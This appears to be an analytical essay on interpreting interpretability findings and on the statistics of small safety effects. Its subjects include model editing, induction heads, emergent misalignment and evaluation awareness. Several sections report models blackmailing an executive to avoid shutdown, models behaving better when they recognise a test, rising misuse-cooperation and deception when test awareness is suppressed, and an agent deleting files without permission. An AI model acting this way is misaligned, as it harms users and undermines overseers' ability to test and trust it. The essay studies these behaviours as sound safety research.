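Hase and colleagues largely answered this objection with their other experiments. They tried four editing methods on several related problems, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 points. The link was clearest when they made editing as similar to tracing as possible, by training the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing then added about 3 points (p < 0.0001). The link was almost certainly real, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked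 better than using the tracing results to choose one.

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing still shows where a model carries information about a fact on the way to its answer, which is a different question from where to intervene to change the answer. All layers write to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what the others add. Their results come from short English statements and two models with at most 6 billion parameters, so they may not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

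Even a successful edit can fail to carry over to other wordings of the same fact. Niu and colleagues used ROME to change the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The model then completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Ottawa is the" with "capital of Canada". ROME scored 96 to 100% on the original wording but much lower on sets of reversed statements and synonyms.

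Some researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B because its tracing found the largest gap between MLP and attention effects there. But it also compares the results of editing eight candidate ranges of layers, using 1,000 facts for each. This comparison doesn't depend on the tracing because it measures editing success directly.

### Two definitions of in-context learning

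In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to predict later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, suggested that most of it might come from induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. For example, after "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once, they make "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs".

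Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Early in training, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, just as induction heads formed. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports experiments that altered the models. One-layer models normally can't form induction heads and show little in-context learning, but both appeared after the researchers changed the architecture to make such heads possible. In small models without MLP blocks, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not run ablations on their largest models, though, and called the overall evidence "preliminary and indirect". They warned that some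 other mechanism might form at the same point in training and account for part of the change.

Many readers dropped these qualifications and also changed the meaning of the claim. "In-context learning" more often refers to few-shot learning, in which the model continues the pattern of a few worked examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues had explained that they were measuring something else, but induction heads became the usual explanation for few-shot learning too.

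*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) offered a rival explanation. It identified attention heads whose outputs represent the task, such as turning a singular noun into a plural. Some of the most influential of these heads did not behave like induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked all heads on both behaviors and took the top 2% for each. The two groups shared few heads, but heads that scored high on one behavior tended to score fairly high on the other. Ablating induction heads could therefore harm in-context learning simply because some of them also carried function vectors.

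To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still lowered it substantially.

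The order was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. These results still support the original claim about predicting later tokens in ordinary text, but induction heads are a much weaker explanation of few-shot learning in larger models.

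Induction heads may still matter for few-shot learning in a way these ablations can't detect. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training and changed later, but they saw no head change in the opposite direction. They speculate that models need the simpler induction mechanism to learn the more complex function-vector one. Ablating heads in a trained model can't test this, because the learning has already happened.

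### Does self-preservation drive blackmail?

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that in simulations, models from every major developer they tested were sometimes willing to harm the company they worked for. In one scenario, an AI assistant reads emails revealing that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. The report, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints in part, attributed such behavior to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. The researchers knew of no such cases in real use.

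*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether self-preservation statements in the models' written reasoning affect their decision to blackmail people. A reader who sees a sentence such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" could naturally conclude that the models blackmail people in order to survive. Researchers can intervene on a sentence in a way similar to how they intervene on a component of the network.

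The researchers collected 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. For every sentence, they had the model rewrite its reasoning from that point 100 times and looked at the versions in which a different idea replaced the sentence. A deleted idea often reappeared later, so they kept deleting it until it no longer came back. They then compared the outcomes with and without the idea, sorting them into six categories that ranged from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

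Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to eliminate, usually disappearing after one to four deletions. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. A general inequality puts this on a more familiar scale:

largest change in the probability of any outcome ≤ √(KL/2)

If the divergence is in nats, removing a statement about survival changed the probability of blackmail by at most about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Sentences in which the model planned what to do, such as writing an email that threatens to reveal the affair, had more influence. This fits Anthropic's description of strategic reasoning quite well, but it doesn't support the idea that statements about survival led the models to blackmail.

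Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, and the effect depended heavily on where the sentences came from. Sentences written by people or taken from other transcripts had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A researcher who used only handwritten sentences might have concluded that ethical doubts make no difference. For self-preservation, the effects stayed small with every method.

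Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and say it is not definitive, because they examined only the text, not the model's internal state. Elsewhere in the paper they are less cautious and suggest that the sentences are mostly rationalizations after the fact.

Their test is also limited because every rewritten transcript still begins with the emails about the shutdown and an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to pursue its goals. A model could respond to the threat without writing that it wants to survive. Removing the threat from the prompt would test this more directly than removing sentences from the reasoning.

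### Four kinds of overreading

Researchers studying knowledge neurons treated a shift in probability as a change in behavior. How many answers flip depends on how close the model's decisions were before the shift. Suppose a model assigns the right word 20 times the probability of the wrong one, and an ablation cuts this ratio to 5. The probability of the wrong word rises from about 5% to 17%, but the model's top choice stays the same. If the ratio had started at 3, the same fourfold cut would have flipped the answer. Researchers therefore have to count changed answers as well as measure probabilities, and use test prompts where the decisions are about as close as those in real use.

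Another mistake is to assume that the place where a decision shows up is also where it was caused. The most extreme example comes from a separate experiment by Macar and colleagues, in which a model decided whether to interview job applicants. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time, but that sentence had almost no causal effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

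Causal tracing is less vulnerable to this mistake because it intervenes on the model. But it shows only that an activation can restore an answer after the researcher has damaged the prompt. Readers read too much into tracing results, but Meng and colleagues did so first, when they used them to decide which layer to edit.

Treating the average causal tracing result as a rule for every fact is also a mistake. On average, the effect peaks in MLP blocks in the middle layers and in attention blocks near the output. Niu and colleagues found many individual facts that don't show this division. Hase and colleagues found many whose largest effects were in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 of GPT-J, outside the range that editing methods usually target. Readers of induction head research made a similar mistake when they applied results from small models to large ones. Publishing results for each fact and each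 model size would make both mistakes easier to avoid.

Readers of the blackmail transcripts can easily mistake a label for a motive. A language model labeled sentences "self-preservation" based on their meaning, which doesn't establish what effect the sentences have. Labels for internal components have the same problem. For example, "anti-sycophancy" directions often made models disagree even with users who were right.

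*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues more generally against reading beliefs, desires or intentions directly from a model's internal states. One example is a probe that seemed to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. Its developers had trained it on affirmative statements, and it failed when other researchers tried it on negated ones, so it had not been tracking truth in general. Later probes did better on negation, but Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept a client's story. Both states guide what a person does, and the difference appears only when the stakes or the evidence change, so they want researchers to combine internal measurements with tests of behavior across many situations.

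## How large must an effect be to matter for safety?

An effect matters for safety if its size changes what someone should do. Whether it does depends on how often people use the model, how bad each harmful act is, and what a response would require. A rise of 0.005 percentage points in the rate of harmful acts can be a serious problem in one product and too small to act on in another.

### Five hundred more harmful acts a day

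Suppose an AI agent deletes a user's files without permission in 0.010% of uses, and an update raises the rate to 0.015%. At 10 million uses a day, daily deletions rise from 1,000 to 1,500. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also projects failures by multiplying the number of queries by the measured failure rate.

The developer would need a very large test to notice the change. For an 80% chance of a significant difference at the 5% level, the number of trials for each version is

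n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This comes to about 780,000. With 1,000 trials of each version, there is a 78% chance that neither version deletes anything, and the developer might conclude that the update made no difference.

Whether 500 extra deletions justify a response depends on what the response costs:

smallest change worth acting on = daily cost of the response / (uses per day × harm per act)

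If a filter costs $5,000 a day and each deletion costs a user $100, the filter breaks even by preventing 50 deletions a day. At 10 million uses a day, that requires lowering the deletion rate by 0.0005 percentage points, a tenth of the change the update caused. At 10,000 uses a day, it requires lowering the rate by 0.5 percentage points, a hundred times that change.

A rare harm can matter more than a common one if it is severe enough. At 10 million uses a day, lowering the rate of flattering answers from 20% to 19% would prevent 100,000 of them daily, which is 200 times the 500 extra deletions. The deletions still matter more if one deletion is over 200 times as bad as one flattering answer.

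For a harm so severe that a single case is too many, the relevant figure is the chance that it happens at least once. If p is the probability of harm per use, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ over N uses. With a probability of one in a billion and 10 million uses a day, the chance over a year is about 97%.

These projections also depend on what counts as a use and what counts as a failure. A failure rate measured on requests for harmful content applies only to such requests, which may be a tiny share of the 10 million. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* repeats its projections with broader definitions of failure. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, so its projected number of failures depends heavily on whether gibberish counts as a failure.

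### When do small effects add up?

Psychologists have argued about small effects for decades. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variation in whether a major-league baseball player gets a hit in a single at-bat is due to differences in skill. He took the players' true batting averages to have a mean of 0.270 and a standard deviation of 0.025, which gives

share due to skill = 0.025² / (0.270 × 0.730) = 0.0032

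or about a third of 1%. When he asked 61 members of Yale's psychology department to guess the figure, their median answer was 25%.

Skill nevertheless matters a lot in baseball. A batter who averages 0.320 gets nearly 50% more hits than one who averages 0.220. Skill explains so little of the variation in a single at-bat because the result is either a hit or no hit, and chance strongly influences which. Chance mostly averages out over a season, so with 550 at-bats the same calculation attributes about 64% of the variation in players' season averages to skill.

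The agent's update is an even more extreme case. Which version of the agent handled a request explains about 0.0005% of the variance in whether it deleted files, yet the update causes 500 more deletions a day.

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, built on Abelson's argument. They consider a correlation of 0.05, slightly below the one in the baseball example, very small for a single event but potentially important over many. They also object to squaring correlations to get variance explained. If a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads, the dime explains 80% of the variance in winnings and the nickel 20%, although the dime is worth only twice as much. *Small Effects* (Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow, 2022) went further, arguing that most complex psychological phenomena have many causes with small individual effects, and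 that journals encourage researchers to exaggerate by demanding large effects.

Critics such as Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) replied in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* that researchers have to show that an effect accumulates, with empirical evidence or at least a falsifiable argument. They also dispute a favorite example, the correlation of 0.03 between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack. The correlation is small largely because most people in the sample would not have had an attack anyway. Similarly, bulletproof vests hardly affect the death rate in a population where few people get shot. Aspirin has a substantial effect on the people at risk, so the example doesn't show that small effects generally matter.

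In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues list mechanisms that can enlarge or shrink an effect. Repetition can enlarge it, and so can a chain of consequences, as when a message persuades one voter who then influences friends. But people may also get used to a stimulus, resist it, or return to where they started. Funder and Ozer had already accepted that some effects level off or reverse, which means much of the disagreement is about who has to provide the evidence.

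The critics' demand seems reasonable, though it matters more for some AI effects than others. Researchers can add up separate deletions across 10 million uses as long as the measured rate holds for those uses. Claims that effects accumulate within a task or a person need more support. If an agent makes a serious mistake on 0.1% of its steps, the chance of at least one in a 200-step task is 18%, but only if the mistakes are independent. The harm will also be smaller if the agent catches some of them. Slight flattery might gradually distort a user's judgment, or the user might learn to discount it. Researchers would have to follow users over time to find out.

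### Zero harmful acts in a thousand trials

If a developer runs n independent trials and sees no harmful acts, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

or about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications. After 1,000 clean trials, the rate could still be 0.3%, which at 10 million uses a day means 30,000 harmful acts.

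A reported rate of "0%" may be even less informative. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that readers can't tell whether it means no harmful acts occurred unless they know the number of trials and the rounding rule. If the developer rounded to the nearest whole percent, the measured rate could have been almost 0.5%.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, handles a zero count better. Its evaluator made no false admissions in a test of 20 components. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false admission rate and accepts the result because this is below the 20% tolerance set in advance. It also warns that the limit does not apply to kinds of component that were not tested.

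The developer of the file-deleting agent would need about 20,000 trials without a deletion to rule out a rate of 0.015%. But if the true rate were 0.010%, 20,000 trials would produce two deletions on average, and the chance of seeing none would be 14%. So a model that is only slightly better than the limit will usually fail this test, and the developer will need many more trials to show that it is acceptable.

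The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording a query without changing its meaning can affect how likely the model is to give a harmful answer. A thousand answers to one query are therefore weak evidence about other queries, but estimates from many queries can approximate the risk on new ones.

Developers can learn more from the same queries by measuring each query's probability of getting a harmful answer instead of counting failures. A query that got a safe answer may still have had a 1% chance of getting a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance, p, for each query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as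 the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set.

The method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. That is useful for finding problems early, but a factor of ten may be the difference between an acceptable risk and an unacceptable one. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which would not hold if attackers invented a new approach.

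### Warning and reassurance

Suppose the developer runs 780,000 trials of each version and measures an increase of 0.005 percentage points. The 95% interval is about 0.0015 to 0.0085 points, or 150 to 850 extra deletions a day. Even the low end may justify an investigation, which commits the developer to little. But the result can't reassure anyone who would object to 600 extra deletions a day. As in an equivalence test, reassurance requires the interval's upper limit to be below the level that matters.

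How much a single harmful answer should worry a developer, or a clean result reassure one, depends on how common the harm might be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the hypothesis that harm occurs at a given rate with the hypothesis that it occurs at half that rate, for a test of 520 prompts. The table applies Kaur's formulas, assuming the two hypotheses start out equally likely.

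| Rates compared | Probability of the higher rate after no harmful answers | After one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.2% or 0.1% | 37% | 54% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

When the harm is rare, a test of 520 prompts would probably find nothing at either rate, so a clean result hardly changes the probability. At rates below about 0.13%, one harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean result.

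Kaur defends benchmarks against critics who consider them almost worthless, emphasizing that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer when the higher rate is above 0.13%. This is partly right, since 520 clean prompts are good evidence against a rate of 1%. But a single harmful answer would be reassuring too, because a 1% rate would produce about five. A single harmful answer is both a warning and weaker evidence than a clean result only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

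If a harmful answer is reproducible, it shows that the model can produce such an answer. As Kaur notes, a test that finds no harmful answers is almost no evidence that the model cannot produce one.

For rare harms, a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones helps more than a longer test. Suppose a skilled attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the attack would also succeed against 85% of safe models, one failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. So to judge how reassuring a failed attack is, developers also need to know how often it succeeds against safe models. These success rates are illustrative,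 and developers rarely have models known to be safe or unsafe on which to measure them.

### Many times as often, but only a few points

A large ratio can come from a small absolute change, especially when the comparison rate is close to zero. A recent study of emergent misalignment is an example. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or subtly harmful medical advice, makes it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. One explanation is that this training strengthens "persona features", directions the model had already learned for traits such as toxicity.

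Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this explanation in four open models. They trained some copies of each model on harmful advice and others on good advice, then used sparse autoencoders to find the features whose activity differed most. They selected 25 to 39 features per model, mostly ones whose descriptions suggested themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. They then used these features to steer the copies trained on good advice.

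Each run produced 240 answers, 30 to each of eight open-ended questions, and another language model graded them. For each feature, the researchers used the steering strength that produced the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent ones to 10% or less. In three of the models, they also steered with 50 features chosen at random from the 200 whose activity had shifted most.

| Model | Misaligned answers, selected features | Misaligned answers, random features | Ratio | Difference |
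|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% | 77 | 4.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% | 16 | 3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% | 37 | 2.2 points |

The random features are a null baseline, and the selected features produce misaligned answers at a clearly higher rate. But the baseline rate of 0.06% is only about seven misaligned answers in 12,000. Seven more from the random features would halve Gemma 2's ratio while changing the difference between the two rates by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

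Effects also varied widely around these averages. In Gemma 2, three of the 39 selected features produced misaligned answers more than 30% of the time, while most of the others had little effect. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, which was not part of the random comparison, reached 62%. The researchers tried extra steering strengths for promising features, which may have raised the selected features' scores slightly but is unlikely to explain effects that large.

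Without steering, the copies trained on good advice gave at most one misaligned answer in 240. The steering results show what the features can do when someone amplifies them, not how often they cause misaligned answers in normal use. The low rates without steering aren't strong reassurance either. Even zero in 240 is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1.2%, and all the answers came from only eight questions, so the rate on other questions could be much higher.

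The study does provide some evidence about unsteered models. In a copy of Gemma 2 trained on harmful medical advice, subtracting one feature lowered the misalignment rate from 27.5% to 0.4%, which suggests that the feature contributes to the misalignment. However, adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered the rate to 1.25%, so an intervention can suppress misalignment without showing what caused it.

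A company that offers Gemma 2 through a chatbot can't use the 4.63% figure to estimate how often its users will get misaligned answers. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights might give the figure more attention, because anyone who downloads the weights can steer the model.

### Causing harm and predicting it

A feature that distinguishes misaligned models from aligned ones may do little to make a model misaligned. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature's activity had shifted and how well steering with it worked. In Gemma 2, a feature for sarcastic praise was among the five largest shifts for each of the three kinds of harmful advice, but steering with it produced misaligned answers only 10% of the time. A feature for megalomaniacal declarations ranked between 74th and 330th by size of shift, yet steering with it produced misaligned answers 36%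 of the time.

A feature that strongly affects a model's behavior can still be a poor warning sign. The Gemma 3 feature that reached 62% also responds strongly to web pages about fictional villains. A monitor that relied on it might raise an alarm whenever a user asked for help with a thriller.

Developers should therefore judge a monitor by its hit rate, the share of harmful cases that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. Both rates need to be read together with how common the harm is. Suppose a feature flags 90% of the agent's file deletions and 1% of harmless uses. With 10 million uses a day and a deletion rate of 0.010%, the daily totals are:

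| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless uses | 99,990 | 9,899,010 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. If the developer blocked every flagged use, the monitor would stop 900 deletions and interrupt almost 100,000 harmless tasks. That might be acceptable if the agent only had to ask the user for confirmation, but not if it abandoned the task.

An alarm still raises the probability of harm about 90-fold. The developer could send the flagged uses to a second monitor. If that monitor had the same hit and false-alarm rates and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, 810 deletions and about 1,000 harmless uses would remain flagged, so about 45% of the remaining alarms would be real. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because the two monitors may well misclassify some of the same requests.

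These calculations depend on an accurate hit rate, which is hard to measure for a rare harm. If deletions occur in 0.010% of ordinary uses, a developer would have to examine about 500,000 uses to find 50 deletions. Developers can create harmful examples instead, but a monitor may catch those more easily than real ones.

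## What have developers concluded from small effects in their safety assessments?

Developers put models in artificial situations to find out whether they would lie, help a criminal or sabotage their users' work. If a model recognizes the situation as a test, it may behave better than it would in real use, and the developer will then overestimate its safety. Anthropic tries to check for this by weakening the model's internal representation of being in a test and seeing whether its behavior gets worse. In most of these experiments, behavior got slightly worse, so the company had to decide how much a slight change should count.

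### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's representation that it is being tested. It is verbalized if the model writes something like "this looks like a test", and unverbalized if it appears only in the model's activations.

In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company explained that the model often said it recognized the tests and probably recognized them even when it didn't say so. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation.

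Withholding results avoids a false conclusion but doesn't show whether recognizing the test affects the model's behavior. To find out, researchers try to suppress that recognition. They find a direction in the model's activations that represents being in a test, subtract it while the model runs, and repeat the tests. If the model behaves worse, its good behavior may have depended on recognizing the test. If nothing changes, either the good behavior doesn't depend on that recognition or the suppression didn't work.

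### The experiment on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February, describes one such experiment. The researchers recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and one not, and subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's to get four directions. Two came from a varied set of system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). "Fiction vs. Real" came from statements that a scenario was fictional or real. "Testing vs. Conversation" contrasted an assistant being tested through a simulated conversation with one just talking to a user.

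As a null baseline, they built directions the same way from sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. They steered at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 equals the average size of the activations in the middle layer. This was roughly the strongest steering that kept garbled or strange output negligible.

The main test was an automated audit, in which another AI model invented situations, played them out with the model under test and scored its behavior. Subtracting the "Testing vs. Conversation" direction reduced verbalized awareness and moderately increased misaligned behavior. The model mostly became more willing to cooperate with harmful system prompts and with users trying to misuse it. Self-preservation, power-seeking and deception increased less. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller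 effects on both awareness and behavior. The card shows the effect sizes only in charts and describes the overall increases as "modest".

In three further tests, the model could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or blackmail someone. Misaligned behavior stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers subtracted, even where verbalized awareness fell a lot. Sycophancy and cooperation with deceiving users also stayed near zero. Scores on two sets of biology questions didn't change significantly, so the experiment gave no sign that the model was hiding its abilities.

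The researchers then checked whether unverbalized awareness had fallen too. They took 50 random tokens from each response in the blackmail test and interpreted them with an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations. The rate of unverbalized awareness was very high without steering. Steering reduced it substantially, but it remained "fairly high".

That measurement is hard to interpret, because a response counted as aware if any of its 50 readings suggested a test. If the oracle had an independent 1% chance of wrongly detecting awareness at each reading, about 40% of responses would count as aware by mistake. The rule can also hide a real reduction, since a response with one such reading counts the same as a response with twenty.

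Anthropic offers two interpretations of the modest increases. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to take part in harmful misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. In that case, it would do the same with real attempts, so suppressing the representation would remove a safeguard that normally works, and the tests wouldn't overstate the model's safety.

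The blogger thezvi suggests in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this shouldn't be very difficult to test. One way would be to measure the same representation on real attempts at misuse. The second reading becomes more plausible if the representation is as active there as in the tests, and the first does if it is active only in the tests.

### The same method on other models

Anthropic has used versions of this experiment since Claude Sonnet 4.5, changing the directions, the strength and the controls along the way.

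| Model | Steering | Null baseline | Main result | Size given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Strength tuned by hand | Random SAE features | Misaligned actions rose from 0 to at most 8–9% on one test | Yes |
| Opus 4.5 | Middle layer, strength 0.25 | Random SAE features | Slight increases in a few settings | No |
| Opus 4.6 | All layers, strength 0.1 | Unrelated sentence pairs | Moderate increase in audits from one direction of four | No |
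| Mythos Preview | All layers, strength 0.1 | Unrelated sentence pairs | Moderate increase in audits from all three directions | No |

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports results on 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. Sonnet 4.5 said it was in a test more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action. The researchers then subtracted each of 14 directions, ten of them SAE features, from the model's activations. Every direction they subtracted made the model less likely to say it was being tested. Some also led to misaligned actions, mostly on 1 to 5% of prompts and at most on 8 to 9%. Subtracting ten random SAE features reduced mentions of being tested by less and led to no misaligned actions.

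Going from 0 to 8 misaligned actions in 100 scenarios is not a tiny effect. A paired test would give a p-value of about 0.008 if the direction had been chosen beforehand, but it was the best of 14, and a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to 0.11. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because several directions had some effect and the random features had none in about 1,000 responses.

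Anthropic emphasizes that even the most effective steering left Sonnet 4.5 below the 11% rate of the older Sonnet 4. A sample of 100 prompts is too small to establish that difference, because a measured rate of 8% has a 95% interval of about 4 to 15%, which includes 11%.

The effect also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression produced one or a few misaligned actions, and in a test about financial crimes it produced none. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was "genuinely fairly aligned", but also concluded that its good behavior depended partly on awareness. An earlier version of the model reacted more strongly to suppression, and its rate of misaligned behavior sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. This suggests that later training also improved behavior for reasons unrelated to awareness.

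The researchers also tested whether awareness features predict behavior without steering. They collected ten responses to each of the 100 prompts from the earlier version. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished aligned from misaligned ones only weakly, though better than chance. Anthropic concluded that the features explain a "small but nonzero" share of the variation. This wording is suitably cautious, but readers can't tell from it how small the share is.

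Before Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed training material that it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness. The company reported in the model's card that suppressing this awareness modestly increased misaligned behavior in audits, but that random features had similar, weaker effects. Some of the increase therefore probably came from disturbing the model rather than from reducing its awareness. On tests of deception and sycophancy, some directions made the model behave worse and others better, and random features sometimes changed the scores just as much. Anthropic concluded that awareness was unlikely to severely affect those tests.

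Anthropic also inferred that awareness affected Opus 4.5 less than Sonnet 4.5. This is the weaker of the two conclusions because, as Anthropic acknowledged, the two experiments used somewhat different directions and tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports an experiment that steered an early version of the model by subtracting directions that represented recognizing a test, being sensitive to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Subtracting any of the three moderately increased misaligned behavior, mainly cooperation with misuse. The average deception score rose slightly because of small changes in ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with steering, the model behaved better on average than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

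The result for Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after publishing that card, was less reassuring. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026), a blogger's account, quotes a passage saying that suppression increased deceptive behavior more than it had in recent earlier models. According to another summary, longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, Anthropic said the finding deserved further work and had not fully resolved it before release. The increase may still have been small, since deception had barely changed in Mythos Preview.

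thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 verbalized evaluation awareness more often than its recent predecessors. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. It said this had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects", but that the trend deserved close attention.

### What a rate near zero can hide

The near-zero rates of blackmail and sabotage in Opus 4.6 could mean the model wouldn't do these things. They could also reflect a floor effect, where a behavior is so rare to begin with that the test can't detect an increase. Sonnet 4.5's sabotage test had 50 trials, and a result of zero in 50 is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. More tempting scenarios would make an increase easier to detect.

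A bigger problem is that the suppression was incomplete. After steering, Opus 4.6 often still represented the blackmail scenario as a test. If it recognized the test both with and without steering, similar behavior in the two conditions is little evidence of what it would do if it didn't recognize the test. The suppression was incomplete partly because the researchers limited the steering strength to keep the output coherent, and that strength may not be enough to remove awareness of the test.

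*Tim Hua's Shortform* made a related criticism of the Opus 4.5 experiment. Hua, whose research supplied some of Anthropic's contrasting prompts, wanted verbalized awareness to be as low as possible, perhaps zero, and suggested steering at several layers instead of only the middle one. Anthropic steered at every layer of Opus 4.6. Verbalized awareness almost disappeared from the blackmail test, but unverbalized awareness did not.

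That result supports a commenter's reply to Hua, which suggested that steering might make a model less inclined to mention its suspicions without removing them. Hua expected the suspicions and the mentions of them to fall together, especially if the steering directions came from contrasting prompts rather than from examples of the model talking about tests. Both did fall in Opus 4.6, but by very different amounts.

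A positive control by Hua's team provides some evidence that the method can work. The team trained models to behave differently in tests and in real use, then used steering to bring out the real-use behavior on prompts that the models would normally have treated as tests. But the researchers had deliberately trained the models' behavior to depend on awareness of being tested, and a dependence that arises by accident may be harder to remove.

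A small average can also hide a larger effect that occurs on only some turns. Anthropic looked for awareness in its audits of Mythos Preview using natural language readings, which are written descriptions of the model's activations. Of the model's turns, 7.6% showed awareness, 83.0% showed none, and the rest were ambiguous. If suppressing awareness changed behavior only on the turns where the model was aware, an average increase of 0.1 points would mean an increase of about 1.3 points on those turns.

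Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that provoked the most unverbalized awareness and the others. This is some evidence against a large hidden effect, though the scenarios differed in many other ways. The 7.6% figure is also uncertain, because a probe for awareness agreed only weakly with the readings.

The readings showed much less awareness of being tested in real use. It appeared in only seven of about 2,700 turns (about 0.3%) from coding sessions inside Anthropic. These sessions were mostly less dramatic than the audits, and Anthropic notes that real high-stakes situations might also make the model suspect a test.

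### What else the directions may contain

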